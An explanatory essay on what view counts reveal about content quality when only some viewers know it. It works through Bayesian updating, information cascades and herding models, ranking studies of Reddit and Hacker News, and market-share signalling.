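# Inferring content quality from view counts when only some viewers know the quality

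## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

A view count is the number of times people have opened an item online. Platforms display it beside videos, songs and articles, and many people treat it as a rough guide to quality. The reliability of this guide is a question in social learning theory, the branch of economics and game theory that studies how people revise their beliefs after observing what others do.

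A woman with a leaking tap finds a forty-minute video lesson on fixing it, with 12,000 views. She can't judge the lesson before watching it, and she doesn't want to waste forty minutes on a bad one. A few of the people who found the video before her knew whether the plumber's lessons were good, and watched only if they were. The rest didn't know, and either took a chance or watched because a few thousand people already had. The problem is to estimate how likely the lesson is to be good from a view count that combines all these viewers.

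In *Emergence of Equilibria from Individual Strategies in Online Content Diffusion*, Altman, De Pellegrini and colleagues (2012) asked what people can deduce about quality from a view count when only some viewers know the quality. They had YouTube in mind, which by their figures drew more than a trillion views in 2011. They answered with a game in which each viewer waits until the count has passed a number he chooses.

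Economists had been studying much the same question about other numbers for twenty years. In the stock example, customers often pick the busier of two restaurants because they infer that the people inside know something about its quality, as Veeraraghavan and Debo (2009) note in *Joining Longer Queues*. Caminal and Vives (1996), in *Why Market Shares Matter*, studied two competing firms whose customers have unequal information. Those customers rationally take a high market share as a sign of a good product, so the firms compete for share harder than short-run profit would justify. *Market Share Indicates Quality* (2014) defends the inference more generally, arguing that when prices are fixed, the product with the larger share is more likely to be the better one. This result requires few assumptions about how customers behave and holds even though some follow the crowd and others avoid it.

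Queueing models come closest to the view-count problem because they explicitly divide customers into those who know the quality and those who don't. In *Signaling Quality via Queues* (2012), Debo, Parlour and Rajan model informed customers who join a line only if it is shorter than a limit that depends on quality, so other customers can infer something about quality from the line's length. In *Inferring Quality from Wait Time* (2016), Kremer and Debo attribute the link between long waits and good products to the informed customers. Without them, wait time would not indicate quality.

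### Terms

Here, an item's quality is hidden and is either good or bad. Watching a good item is worth +1, watching a bad one is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0. This simplification fits best where viewers want the same thing. It suits a video about fixing a dripping tap better than a comedy, because people disagree about what is funny but not about whether the tap still drips.

An *informed viewer* knows the quality before choosing and watches only good items. An *uninformed viewer* knows only what the platform shows and the *prior*, written π, which is the probability that the item is good before anyone looks at a count. Altman and colleagues give the natural reading of a prior of 0.75: of every four similar items, the viewer expects three to be good. An *exposure* is one person meeting the item and deciding whether to watch it, and a *skip* is an exposure that ends without a view. The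 *informed share*, φ, is the fraction of the people who meet the item that is informed. (The word "viewer" covers people who end up skipping.)

With these payoffs, watching an item that is good with probability q is worth q − (1 − q) on average. This is positive exactly when q exceeds one half, so a viewer should watch in that case. The decision therefore depends on how the view count should change q.

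### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability after an observation. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that the item is good with the probability that it is bad. A probability of 0.25 is the same as odds of 1 to 3. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the item is good than if it is bad. The posterior is the viewer's probability that the item is good, given the observation.

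Suppose one in four lessons of this kind is good. The prior odds that a lesson is good are 1 to 3, and watching is worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, so the woman with the leak should skip the video. Then a neighbour recommends it. He recommends 80 per cent of the good lessons he sees and 20 per cent of the bad ones, so his recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 4 to 3, a probability of 4/7 or about 57 per cent, so she should watch it.

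A second neighbour with the same habits, who has also seen the video and has not spoken to the first, recommends it too. This multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 3, or a probability of about 84 per cent. If the second neighbour instead simply repeats whatever the first tells him, he would make the same recommendation whether the lesson was good or bad. The likelihood ratio of his recommendation is then 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 3. An observation that is equally probable either way provides no evidence, however many times it recurs.

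### The simple binary model

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) independently showed how quickly a line of sensible people can reach the state of the second neighbour. The simple binary model below follows the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021).

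Good and bad quality are equally likely at the start. People choose one after another, in an order everyone knows, and each sees what all the earlier people chose but not why. Each also has a private signal, a hint that is right with probability p. Given the quality, the hints are independent. Let p be 0.7, so that a favourable hint has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and an unfavourable one has a ratio of 3/7. A person whose odds are exactly even follows her own hint.

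Ann chooses first and has only her hint to go on, so she watches if it is favourable and skips if it is not. Anyone who sees her choice can infer her hint. If she watches, the table gives the odds for the people who choose after her.

| Person | Earlier choices | Own hint | Odds, good to bad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Ann watched | favourable | 49 to 9 | watch |
| Bob | Ann watched | unfavourable | 1 to 1 | skip |
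| Carol | Ann and Bob watched | favourable | 343 to 27 | watch |
| Carol | Ann and Bob watched | unfavourable | 7 to 3 | watch |

Bob's choice still depends on his hint, so Carol can infer both hints from the record. If both people watched, she knows that both hints were favourable. One unfavourable hint cannot outweigh two favourable ones, so she correctly watches whatever her own hint is.

Carol would have watched whatever her hint, so her view has a likelihood ratio of 1 and Dan, who comes fourth, learns nothing from it. He starts from the same odds of 49 to 9 that she did, makes the same calculation and also watches whatever his hint. So does everyone after him. The chance that the item is good, judged from the record, therefore stays at 49/58, or about 84 per cent, from the second view to the 12,000th.

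Likewise, two skips at the start make everyone after them skip. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their hints cancel and Carol is back where Ann began. People therefore keep acting on their own hints only as long as each successive pair splits. With p at 0.7, a pair agrees 58 per cent of the time, so on average about three and a half people act on their own hints before the rest stop doing so. Weaker hints barely change this. Even when p is just above one half, the average stays under four, and the chance that people are still acting on their own hints after the first twenty is below one in a thousand.

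When the item is good, the line ends up permanently skipping it about 16 per cent of the time. If people could see one another's hints as well as their choices, almost everyone would eventually choose correctly. The result also depends on what people do when the odds are even. In the 1992 version by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, they toss a coin, so Bob's view is weaker evidence about his hint. For p = 0.7, their formula gives a correct outcome about 75 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 70 per cent for a person deciding alone.

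Banerjee gives a starker example. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and everyone knows there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better. Ninety-nine of them have hints that favour B, but the one whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint cancels the first person's, which leaves the prior, and the prior slightly favours A, so she goes there too. The third person learns nothing from her choice, so he faces the same choice she did. All hundred end up in A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own hint, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the people behind her a herd externality. In his formal model, a large population does better if the first few people must choose without seeing anyone else's choice.

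### Herds and cascades

These stories contain both a herd and a cascade, which are easy to confuse. A *herd* is a run of people who all make the same choice. A *cascade* is a situation in which people choose the same action regardless of their private information. A herd is visible in the record of choices, but a cascade depends on the reasoning behind them, and only a cascade stops information from accumulating. If ten people each get a favourable hint and choose to watch without seeing what the others chose, they form a herd but not a cascade, and their ten views are ten pieces of evidence. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that with other kinds of private signal, herds must form although cascades may never arise.

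Cascades are also fragile. If a reviewer publishes one unfavourable hint, no more reliable than Carol's, after 12,000 people have watched, the odds fall from 49:9 back to 7:3. The next person with an unfavourable hint of her own is then at even odds and skips. One public hint can do this because the 12,000 views carry no evidence beyond Ann's and Bob's hints.

### Knowledge in a few heads

In the binary model everyone has a little information about quality, whereas in the view-count problem some people know the quality and the rest know nothing about it. You can't tell the two apart from a single choice. Suppose 40 per cent of people are informed and the others, who have an even prior and no view count to look at, toss a coin. A random person then views a good item with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, as in Ann's case.

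The two populations behave differently once people can see what others did. After two early views, everyone in the binary model ignores her own hint. In the divided population, the uninformed may well start copying, but the informed 40 per cent choose as before because they already know the item's quality. So as long as φ is above zero, a good item is more likely than a bad one to get a view at every later exposure.

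Smith and Sørensen show that, in general, wrong herds can arise if and only if private signals have bounded strength, meaning that no signal can shift the odds by more than some fixed factor. In the example above the factor is 7/3, and two early choices are enough to exceed it. An informed viewer's knowledge has no such limit. But their theorem assumes that people see earlier choices one by one, and a view count is only a total. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch note that a total can be as informative as the whole history in their model, but that total is the number who adopted minus the number who refused, and a view count gives only the number who adopted.

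It also matters whether people can tell who the experts are. If everyone recognises that the first person to choose is slightly better informed, she starts a cascade at once, because Bob defers to her even when his hint points the other way. If she had perfect information, the cascade would always be correct. According to an earlier draft of the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the juniors from echoing the eldest.

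Nobody can tell from a view count which viewers knew the quality. The closest precedent is Banerjee's formal model, in which some people have a signal, others have none, and no one can find out which kind of person chose before her. His signals are sometimes false, so a crowd can settle on a mistake that nobody in it has the knowledge to correct, whereas informed viewers, as defined here, are never wrong.

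### Conformity and visibility

People also follow counts for reasons other than inference. Cai, Chen and Fang (2007), in *Observational Learning*, name the two that most complicate measuring learning from others' choices. People may want to conform, or they may simply notice what others have chosen. Learning, conformity and noticing can all produce the same rising curve of views, but they affect different quantities in the viewer's decision.

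Learning changes the posterior: the woman with the leak watches because 12,000 views make her think the lesson is more likely to work.

A taste for conformity gives viewers a reason to follow view counts apart from learning about quality. Someone who enjoys a series more because her colleagues will be talking about it on Monday gains from following a high count even if the count is worthless as evidence of quality. Cai and colleagues suspect that this matters more for songs and other popular culture, where shared experience is much of the pleasure, than for a private meal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch note that uniformity based on a taste for conformity becomes harder to break as more people join, whereas a cascade is as easy to break after a million followers as after two. The two motives can also operate together. *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* reports a field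 experiment at a financial brokerage in which both learning and social utility affected investment decisions.

Making an item more visible changes how many people see it. A diner choosing from a menu of about sixty dishes may order one listed on a card at her table simply because she has read about it. Cai and colleagues separated this effect from learning by giving some tables a card with the five best-selling dishes and others a card with five dishes described only as samples. Listing a dish as a sample had little effect on orders, while listing it as a bestseller increased them considerably more. Online, visibility adds views even when nobody's beliefs change. If a site puts a video at the top of its page, more people see it, and the uninformed viewers among them watch it at the same rate they watch any other video.

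## How a few informed viewers leave a trace in the count

Suppose a platform hides the plumbing video's view count from the first hundred people who come across it, then tells the woman with the leak that 37 of them watched. None of the hundred could see the count, so each decided alone. In this simplest version of the problem, only the informed viewers can make a good video's count differ from a bad one's.

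### Two viewing rates

Let u be the probability that an uninformed person watches, perhaps because she likes the title or has a free evening. It is the same for good and bad items. In the earlier coin-toss example, φ was 0.4 and u was 0.5. For any values, the two viewing rates are:

rate for a good item: g = φ + (1 − φ)u

rate for a bad item: b = (1 − φ)u

The uninformed add the same amount to both rates, so the rates differ by exactly φ, whatever u is. If one person in ten is informed and the uninformed watch 30 per cent of the time, then g = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 and b = 0.27. Out of 100 exposures, a good lesson should get about 37 views, about 27 of them from uninformed people, and a bad lesson should get about 27.

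Chance can hide this ten-view difference. With 100 exposures, the standard deviation of the count (the usual measure of its random spread) is between four and five views, so a good lesson can easily end up with 32 views.

### How much evidence 37 views provide

A particular sequence of k views and N − k skips has probability g^k × (1 − g)^(N − k) if the item is good, and the same expression with b in place of g if it is bad. The number of possible sequences is the same in both cases and cancels out:

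likelihood ratio = (g/b)^k × ((1 − g)/(1 − b))^(N − k)

In the example, each view multiplies the odds that the lesson is good by 0.37/0.27, or about 1.37, and each skip multiplies them by 0.63/0.73, or about 0.86. The 37 views together raise the odds by a factor of roughly 116,000, and the 63 skips cut them by a factor of roughly 10,700. The combined likelihood ratio is about 10.8.

| Views out of 100 | Likelihood ratio | Chance the lesson is good, from even odds | Chance the lesson is good, from odds of 1 to 3 |
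|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 10.8 | 92% | 78% |
| 32 | 1.07 | 52% | 26% |
| 27 | 0.11 | 10% | 3% |

Thirty-two views are almost no evidence, because that count is about equally probable for a good lesson and a bad one. If the woman initially thinks the lesson is as likely to be good as bad, she should watch it if it has at least 32 views. If only one lesson in four is good, she should watch it only if it has at least 35.

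With the cut-off at 32, she still skips a good lesson about 13 per cent of the time and watches a bad one about 16 per cent of the time.

### Why a small informed share needs a large audience

The difference between the two expected counts is φN, which grows in proportion to the number of exposures. The random spread of the count is about √(N × r(1 − r)), where r is a viewing rate somewhere near g and b, so it grows only with the square root of N. Dividing the first by the second shows how far the difference stands out from the noise:

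z = φ√N / √(r(1 − r))

A given level of confidence requires a given z. Solving for N gives

N = z² × r(1 − r) / φ²

So the number of exposures needed is roughly proportional to 1/φ², and halving the informed share roughly quadruples it. The next table keeps u at 0.3 and shows how many exposures are needed for a good item's expected count to have a likelihood ratio of 20, enough to raise the probability that the item is good from 50 to 95 per cent.

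| Informed share | Rate if good | Rate if bad | Exposures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 24% | 31 |
| 10% | 37% | 27% | 126 |
| 5% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 504 |
| 1% | 30.7% | 29.7% | about 12,600 |

In the last row, a good lesson should get about 3,870 views and a bad one about 3,740. That difference of about 130 views is the evidence of quality, and a reader who didn't know the exact number of exposures could not detect it.

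The rule does not hold when the uninformed all do the same thing. If they never watch, a single view proves the item is good, because only an informed person would have watched. If they always watch, a single skip proves it is bad. In both cases the number of exposures needed grows only as 1/φ. For example, if one person in ten is informed and the uninformed never watch, 29 exposures without a view lower the odds that the item is good from even to below 1 to 20.

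### When the size of the audience is unknown

Platforms usually show the number of views but not the number of exposures. A good lesson shown to 100 people should get about 37 views, but so should a bad lesson shown to 137, since 0.27 × 137 is about 37. The probability of exactly 37 views is about 8 per cent in either case, so the count alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Partial knowledge of the audience size still helps in judging quality. Suppose the woman knows only that people come across the video at random, at an average rate of 100 a week, and that it has been up for a week. The likelihood ratio for 37 views is then about 5.2, roughly half of what it was when she knew exactly how many people had come across the video.

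Good quality multiplies the expected count by only 1.37 in the example, while one real video may reach thousands of times as many people as another. Suppose that audience size is independent of quality and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of videos reaching between a tenth and ten times the typical audience. Then even a count a hundred times the typical one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

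### Separating visibility from appeal on Reddit and Hacker News

Researchers who study news sites have the same difficulty, because they can see votes but not the people who looked and didn't vote. *Social Dynamics of Digg*, by Hogg and Lerman, is an early attempt to address this on Digg, a site where users voted on news stories. Their probabilistic model separates the extra visibility a story gets through a social network from how interesting users find it. This let them distinguish stories that interested mainly people in the network from stories with wider appeal, which helped them predict a story's eventual popularity from early reactions.

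Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, studied Reddit and Hacker News, a technology news site, because visibility is easier to estimate there. Both sites showed every user roughly the same ranked list of links, so a link's position was a fair guide to how many people saw it. He defined a link's quality as the score it would have received if the site had listed links in random order and hidden their scores.

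Stoddard recorded the position and votes of articles on Hacker News and in five Reddit communities every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. His model treats the expected number of votes in each interval as the product of the article's appeal, position, age and current score. The same article appears in several positions during its life, and many articles pass through each position, so the model can estimate the effect of position separately from the effect of the article.

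Stoddard tested the method on data from MusicLab, an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people could download songs by unknown artists. In eight copies of the MusicLab site, visitors saw download counts and songs ranked by those counts. In a ninth, they saw the songs in random order without counts. He fitted his model to the first eight and used it to predict downloads in the ninth. The predictions were consistently about 10 per cent too low but explained 80 per cent of the variation between songs.

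The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 for Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the Reddit communities. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orderings.) The figure for MusicLab was 0.57. *Popularity Dynamics and Intrinsic Quality in Reddit and Hacker News*, the full version of the study, therefore calls popularity a relatively strong reflection of quality.

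Stoddard's figures probably overstate the link between popularity and quality somewhat, because he estimated quality from the same votes that make up the final scores, and a lucky run of votes raises both. He also had to leave out articles that hardly anyone saw. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and there is no way to know how many of the rest were good. He concludes that popularity is a good guide to quality among articles that get a reasonable amount of attention.

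One Hacker News story, submitted three times in two days, shows how much this first stage can matter. The first two submissions got 6 votes between them and the third got 437. Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* uses this case to argue for a simpler correction than Stoddard's. Social Protocols recorded the rank and votes of every story each minute for several months. The top story on the front page received 10.2 per cent of all votes on the site, while the fortieth story on the new-submissions page received about 0.05 per cent.

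The project uses these shares to calculate how many votes an average story would have collected in the same places at the same times. If users cast nine votes sitewide in one minute, the expected number for an average story in the top position is 0.102 × 9, or about 0.92. The project adds up these expected votes over a story's life and divides the story's actual votes by that sum. A result of 2 means the story drew twice as many votes as an average story would have.

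Small samples need care, so the formula adds 2.3 to both numbers before dividing. A story with 2 votes where an average one would have 1 then scores only 1.3, while a story with 200 votes against 100 scores almost 2. (A further adjustment allows for readers who have already seen a story.)

The stories at the top of the page are presumably better than average, so the votes cast there reflect their quality as well as their position. This method divides by those votes and therefore penalises good stories. Stoddard's model avoids this by estimating the effects of quality and position together.

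Both methods recover something close to g or b, the rate at which people respond to an item once they see it. The woman still needs φ and u to infer quality from that rate. An article with a clever headline and no substance may have a high rate, although votes are probably better evidence of quality than views, since some people read before they vote.

### Comparing two items

Comparison with another item can make up for not knowing the size of the audience. Suppose equal numbers of people meet two lessons, exactly one of which is good, and decide about each separately. Writing out the likelihood ratio for "the first is good" against "the second is good" makes N cancel:

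likelihood ratio = [g(1 − b) / (b(1 − g))]^(difference in views)

In the example, the term in square brackets is about 1.59. If one lesson has 37 views and the other 27, the odds are about 102 to 1 in favour of the first, whether the audience was 100 or 10,000. The woman can choose the lesson with more views without knowing φ and u, because the term in brackets is above 1 whenever some people are informed.

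A market share is a comparison of this kind, which helps explain why customers can learn from it in the model by Caminal and Vives. The two firms in that model sell over two periods without knowing whose product is better. Each customer has a noisy hint about the difference in quality, and some purchases are random. Conze and Kramm (2017), in *The Different Effect of Consumer Learning on Incentives to Differentiate*, explain that customers in the second period see the earlier market shares but not the earlier prices. A firm can therefore cut its price in the first period, sell more, and hope that later customers will mistake the extra sales for a sign of quality.

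In equilibrium, these price cuts don't mislead later customers, who know that both firms have the same reason to cut prices and allow for it. Both firms cut by the same amount, so the difference in their shares still reflects quality. But a firm that stopped cutting would lose share, and customers who expected a low price would take that as a sign of a worse product. Both firms therefore earn less in the first period than they would if customers didn't learn from shares. The more random the purchases are, the less weight later customers give to shares, and the smaller the price cuts.

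Conze and Kramm also study a variant in which sellers choose quantities and later customers see past prices. These customers' estimate of quality equals the true value plus two errors, one from random purchases and one from any difference between what the sellers did and what customers expected. The second error is zero in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, a promoter who brings a video extra exposure does not mislead viewers who expect that amount, but does mislead them by secretly bringing more.

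If the firms do know which product is better, there may be several equilibria, but market shares signal quality in at least one of them. Caminal and Vives (1999), in *Price Dynamics and Consumer Learning*, find that customers learn slowly, so firms have a lasting incentive to influence them. Prices tend to start low and rise on average, although price wars can break out in between.

*Learning from others and herding* (Vives, 2009) gives a general explanation for slow learning. When people combine their own imperfect hints with a noisy public record, they rely less on the hints as the record improves, so each new round of choices adds less information to the record. Reaching a precision that would take about 10 rounds with a noiseless record can take about 1,000 with a noisy one. Learning returns to its normal speed if a constant share of people are perfectly informed, like the informed viewers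 of a video.

### What the woman has to know

The woman needs to know φ and u, as well as the number of exposures, to interpret a single count accurately. For example, if a bad lesson's title attracts 41 per cent of uninformed people instead of the usual 30, the lesson will get about 37 views from 100 exposures, the same as a good lesson with an ordinary title.

She could estimate φ and u from lessons whose quality she has since discovered, if she knows how many people came across them. φ is the viewing rate of the good lessons minus that of the bad ones, and u is the viewing rate of the bad lessons divided by 1 − φ. This works only if uninformed people are no more attracted to bad lessons than to good ones. With φ at 0.1, bad lessons have a higher viewing rate than good ones if their titles attract 42 per cent of uninformed people and the titles of good lessons attract 30 per cent.

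Rough knowledge of how a figure arose may be enough to infer quality from it. *On Information Distortions in Online Ratings* (Besbes and Scarsini, 2018) studies average review scores, which come only from customers who expected to like the product enough to buy it. Customers who take the average at face value generally keep overestimating quality. But if all customers apply the same simple correction for who chose to buy, their estimates converge on the true quality, even though they never see the individual reviews.

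Finally, the choices must be independent. Suppose the hundred people come in 25 groups of four, with one person in each group deciding for everyone, and nine groups watch. The count is 36. If the woman treats it as a hundred separate decisions, she gets a likelihood ratio of 6.8. But only 25 people made a decision, so the correct ratio is 1.6.

Dependence also arises when people see how others responded. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes an experiment on Reddit in which small random boosts to posts' ratings made the posts 24.6 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

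## When uninformed viewers follow the count

In the last section, the hundred people who watched or skipped the plumbing lesson could not see one another's choices. In this section, people arrive one at a time, and the platform shows each of them the full record of earlier views and skips, in order. One in ten is informed. The prior is 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3, so an uninformed person who sees an empty record skips.

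If nobody makes mistakes, only an informed person would be the first to watch a lesson. A single view therefore proves that the lesson is good, and everyone shown the lesson after that watches it. A good lesson gets its first view at the tenth exposure on average, while a bad lesson never gets one.

### Slips and visible skips

People sometimes click on the wrong thumbnail or scroll past something they meant to open. Suppose uninformed people do the opposite of what they intend 5 per cent of the time, while informed people never do. As long as the uninformed intend to skip, the next person watches a good lesson with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 and a bad one with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A view therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, which raises the odds that the lesson is good from 2:3 to about 2.15:1, a probability of 68 per cent, and the uninformed start watching.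 In about a third of these cases the lesson is bad and the view they followed was a mistake.

| Uninformed people intend to | Chance of a view if good | Chance of a view if bad | Likelihood ratio of a view | Likelihood ratio of a skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skip | 14.5% | 4.5% | 3.2 | 0.90 |
| watch | 95.5% | 85.5% | 1.12 | 0.31 |

Once uninformed viewers are watching, another view is hardly any evidence of quality, but a skip is strong evidence that the lesson is bad, because informed people still skip bad lessons. The ratio for a skip is 0.31, which is 1 divided by the first view's ratio of 3.2, so a skip straight after the first view cancels it exactly and returns the posterior to 0.4.

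The small ratios still add up, so after four more views it takes two skips, rather than one, to stop the uninformed from watching. If the first seven people all skip, a single view from the eighth won't persuade the uninformed to watch. The first view can therefore start a herd by itself only if it comes within the first seven exposures. It comes that early for about 67 per cent of good lessons and 28 per cent of bad ones.

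A herd on a bad lesson can't last, because the one viewer in ten who knows the quality keeps skipping it. While the uninformed are watching, 14.5 per cent of people skip a bad lesson and only 4.5 per cent skip a good one. If the skip rate stays above about 8.6 per cent, the odds that the lesson is good fall until the uninformed stop watching. In the simple binary model, by contrast, nobody's hint is strong enough to outweigh two matching choices, so a herd produces no further evidence.

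There is also a limit to how often the record can badly mislead people. For a bad lesson, the odds that it is good rise and fall with each exposure, but their expected value after the next exposure always equals their present value. The average odds across all bad lessons stay at 2 to 3 however long the record grows, so at most about one bad lesson in 28 can ever reach odds of 19 to 1, or 95 per cent confidence that it is good.

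All this assumes that people know φ roughly. Suppose they think 40 per cent of people are informed when only 10 per cent are. They then expect 3 per cent of people to skip a good lesson and 43 per cent to skip a bad one. When a lesson is bad, 14.5 per cent actually skip it, which to them is a better fit for a good lesson than a bad one. The longer the herd lasts, the more confident they become that the lesson is good. Bohren found a similar failure in a model where only some people see earlier choices, and the crowd may never learn the truth if people misjudge the proportion who do.

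### How strong a private belief has to be

The simple binary model is a case of Smith and Sørensen's result that wrong herds can arise only when private signals have bounded strength. Their published article (2000) calls private beliefs *bounded* in this case, and *unbounded* if a single hint, however rare, could make someone almost certain of the truth. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) adds that when the hidden fact has only two possible values, a crowd is sure to learn it only if private beliefs are unbounded, whatever people's tastes, provided their best choice depends on the truth.

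Two examples in a set of lecture notes on Smith and Sørensen's article show the condition's effect. In the first, the prior is even, and a person's own hint can raise her belief that the item is good to no more than two-thirds or lower it to no less than two-fifths. Once the record reaches odds of 2 to 1 against the item, the most favourable hint only brings her back to even odds. Once it reaches 3 to 2 in the item's favour, the least favourable hint also only brings her back to even odds. The record's odds drift towards one of these limits and stay near it.

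For a good item, the odds that it is bad start at 1 and end at either 2/3 or 2. Because their average must stay at 1, they end at 2/3 three-quarters of the time and at 2 the rest of the time. With payoffs of +1 and −1, everyone therefore ends up ignoring a good item a quarter of the time. By the same calculation, everyone ends up watching a bad item half the time.

In the other example, hints can be of any strength. After a long run of views, the odds may be thousands to one in the item's favour, yet a single skip shifts them to slightly worse than 2 to 1 against. Nobody in that model makes mistakes, so a person who skips must have a hint that outweighs the entire record.

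In the plumbing example, a viewer may skip by mistake, so a skip cuts the odds by a factor of only 3.2. These mistakes delay the correction but don't prevent it. Smith and Sørensen proved that background mistakes of this kind do not affect what people learn in the long run.

Opposed tastes can harm learning more than mistakes do. In another example from the notes, 70 per cent of drivers are going to Houston and 30 per cent to Dallas, but they don't know which of two roads goes to which city. If everyone is sure that the high road goes to Houston, 70 per cent take it, and if everyone is sure that it goes to Dallas, 30 per cent do. At some belief in between, the same share of drivers takes the high road wherever it goes. Traffic then carries no information, and the drivers may stay at that belief for ever, each relying on her own hint. Smith and Sørensen call this *confounded learning*. A view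 count could stop being informative in the same way if whatever attracts beginners to a lesson puts professionals off.

So far the hidden fact has had two values, but Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, studies what happens when it has more. Investors decide in turn whether to buy a share that is undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. Buying pays if the share is undervalued, because the price will recover, and also if it is overvalued, because investors can ride the bubble. Each investor's hint is the truth, on a scale from 1 to 3, plus noise that follows a bell curve. An extreme hint can make her almost certain that the share is undervalued or overvalued. But a middling hint is fairly common in all three cases, so no hint can make her almost certain that the price is fair. If investors start out confident enough that buying is right, they all buy, even when the share is fairly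 valued.

Also letting the investors sell a small amount restores learning from every starting belief. Selling is best when the share is overvalued, so buying is now best only when it is undervalued, and a very high hint is overwhelming evidence that it is not undervalued. Chen's condition, *escapability*, is that hints can provide arbitrarily strong evidence against any action. If it fails, herds on the wrong action occur from at least some starting beliefs.

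Chen also shows that the prior can decide whether a crowd learns. In another of his examples, where one action is best in two of three states, a crowd that isn't already stuck learns the right action from almost any prior. It can fail only if the record at some point makes those two states exactly equally likely. With only two states, such as a good or a bad lesson, the prior never decides whether the crowd eventually learns, though a pessimistic one may delay it.

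### Early viewers who could not see the record

Strong hints keep a crowd of followers from settling on the wrong choice. With ordinary hints, the crowd often does better if its first members cannot see one another's choices, as in Banerjee's model. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* with three people, each of whom has a private hint that is right nine times out of ten. The prior is even, and anyone who still considers the odds even after weighing the evidence skips. Carol sees what Ann and Bob chose. In the *star network*, Bob cannot see Ann's choice, so Carol can infer both of their hints and use them along with her own.

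In the *complete network*, Bob sees Ann's choice before making his own. If Ann skips, which happens half the time, Bob skips whatever his hint is, so Carol learns nothing from his choice. For example, if Ann's hint is unfavourable and Bob's and Carol's are favourable, Carol watches in the star network but skips in the complete one. Overall, she is right 97.2 per cent of the time in the star network and 93.6 per cent in the complete one. Seeing Ann's choice doesn't make Bob more accurate, since he is right 90 per cent of the time in both networks.

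A count from viewers who could not see it is therefore better evidence of quality than an equal count from viewers who followed it, at least when everyone has a modest amount of information. Noguchi and colleagues also show when this advantage reverses, by adding conclusive hints, which reveal the truth. They compare networks in which a first group chooses without seeing anyone else's choice and everyone after it sees all earlier choices. When conclusive hints are rare, it is best if only the last person sees the others' choices. As conclusive hints become more common, the ideal first group shrinks, until it is best for everyone to see all earlier choices. If the ordinary hints are poor, full visibility becomes best even when conclusive hints are less common. A visible herd makes a dissenter stand out, and if dissenters often have conclusive hints, their choices add more information than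 is lost when others follow the herd instead of their own hints.

The view-count problem is at the far end of this range, because informed people know the quality and uninformed people have no hints to suppress. In the last section, 10 per cent of people were informed and the rest watched 30 per cent of the time, and it took 126 exposures to raise the probability that a good lesson is good from 50 to 95 per cent. It takes about 40 exposures if the uninformed all skip, apart from slips, and about 57 if they all watch.

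But this advantage exists only for someone who can see the order of the responses. Suppose two of the first three people watched. If the third person skipped, the likelihood ratio is 1.12, and an uninformed person should skip. If the second person skipped, the ratio is 3.2, and an uninformed person should watch.

### Learning from a total

Larson (2015), in *Inertia in social learning from a summary statistic*, studied people who each choose a point on a scale, such as how heavily to irrigate a new crop, and try to get as close as possible to an unknown best value. They arrive in groups, and each person has a hint of her own but sees only the average of earlier choices.

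If everyone published their hints, the precision of the public information would grow in proportion to the number of groups, n. When the average weights every past choice equally, precision grows only with the logarithm of n, so it takes about 22,000 groups to match the precision ten groups would reach by publishing their hints. Vives also found slow learning, but there the equivalent figure was about 1,000.

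The first group's choice enters the average directly, again through the second group, which partly copied it, and again through the third, which copied both. In an example from a 2011 working-paper version of Larson's article, the first group's error accounts for at least 82 per cent of the error of everyone who comes later. These people know that the choices they see partly repeat earlier ones, but they can't correct for it because they don't know who copied whom.

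The remedy in Larson's model is to drop old choices from the average fast enough. If the share of a group's choices that remain in the average shrinks exponentially with time, people learn as fast as if they published their hints. This matters more if the best choice changes over time, because an average that drops old choices too slowly then becomes worthless. By analogy, a count of the past week's views may be a better guide than a lifetime total, though the analogy is loose because his model has no fully informed people and the choices are not yes or no. Larson also finds that keeping old choices can help if people's best choices differ and they don't know how theirs compares with others'.

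People in Larson's model are as rational as their information allows. Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank (2021), in *Sequential Naive Learning*, found that people can also learn from unordered totals with a much cruder rule, even when hints are weak. Each person takes the share of earlier people who watched as her prior, updates it with her own hint by Bayes' rule, and watches with a probability equal to the result. Suppose 60 out of 100 people watched, and she has a favourable hint like Ann's in the binary model, right 70 per cent of the time. The probability she assigns to the content being good rises from 60 to 78 per cent, so she watches with probability 0.78.

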